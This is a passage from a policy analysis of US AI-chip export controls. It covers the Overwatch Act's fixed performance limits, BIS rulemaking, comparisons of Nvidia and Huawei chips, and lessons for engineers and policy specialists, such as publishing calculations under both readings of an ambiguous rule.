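Sacks endorsed a post saying that the Overwatch Act "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". The objection has some force, because a president who can't offer chips has less to trade for rare earths, and nobody knows what the US will need from Beijing in 2028. But the June text of the bill mainly restricts him from loosening controls. BIS could still control more chips than the bill lists, as it did within days in April 2025, though the bill exempts approved American cloud companies from some license requirements outside China.

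Republican Darrell Issa, who voted present, warned that "Congress is not a good regulator". The fixed limits show what he was worried about. Under the June text, BIS could not change them until two years after the strategy report, and then only with an interagency committee's approval. Until then, BIS would have to refuse a new Nvidia chip with a TPP of 5,000 but could approve the H200, which is three times as fast. Huawei's 910C already has a TPP of about 12,000. The rule is presumably meant to discourage companies from designing chips for China just under the limits, but it could soon block chips weaker than anything Chinese companies would want.

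A ban that expires, as the compromise apparently allows, is a reasonable answer to this. Another is to let the limits change sooner but require the government to submit its estimates of Chinese production before each change. Analysts could then argue about the estimates before the decision instead of afterward.

### Lessons for an engineer and a policy specialist

The engineer should read the summary after everyone else has finished shortening it. IFP's headline figure needed only a short qualifier, such as "when it serves a few users at a time". The 20 signatories of the July 2025 letter to Lutnick might then have copied the qualifier along with the figure.

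When a law is ambiguous, hardware analysts and policy practitioners should publish the calculation under both readings. IFP's conclusion about the H20 orders holds under both, but its claim that DeepSeek's training cluster broke the supercomputer rule holds under only one. The policy practitioner is more likely to notice that "single-precision" has two possible meanings in the regulation, and the hardware analyst can work out whether the difference changes the conclusion.

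Hardware analysts and policy practitioners should include the comparison that weakens their case. Huawei's expected output in 2025 roughly matched the H20 orders in computing speed, which gave some support to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim of an "equivalent chip". If critics had published that figure alongside the much lower one for memory bandwidth, they would have had an answer to him ready in July.

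The permanent rule is worth drafting at the same time as the emergency letter. BIS had three months after April 9, 2025, to turn its bandwidth limits into a published rule, and it didn't. Supporters of a bill can also write it early. The Overwatch Act had been through committee and into the Senate's defense bill months before the Nvidia scandal made it urgent, so its supporters didn't have to start writing in November.

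Claims about what is technically possible should be in writing. Foster had only a private assurance from Nvidia to counter the industry association's public statement. An engineer could have asked Nvidia for a short description of the method, or built a demonstration without its cooperation.

Finally, Beijing follows the American debate, and it used talk of tracking and remote shutdown against the H20. Checking which country a chip is in doesn't require the ability to switch it off, and anyone proposing location checks should say plainly that they don't include remote shutdown.
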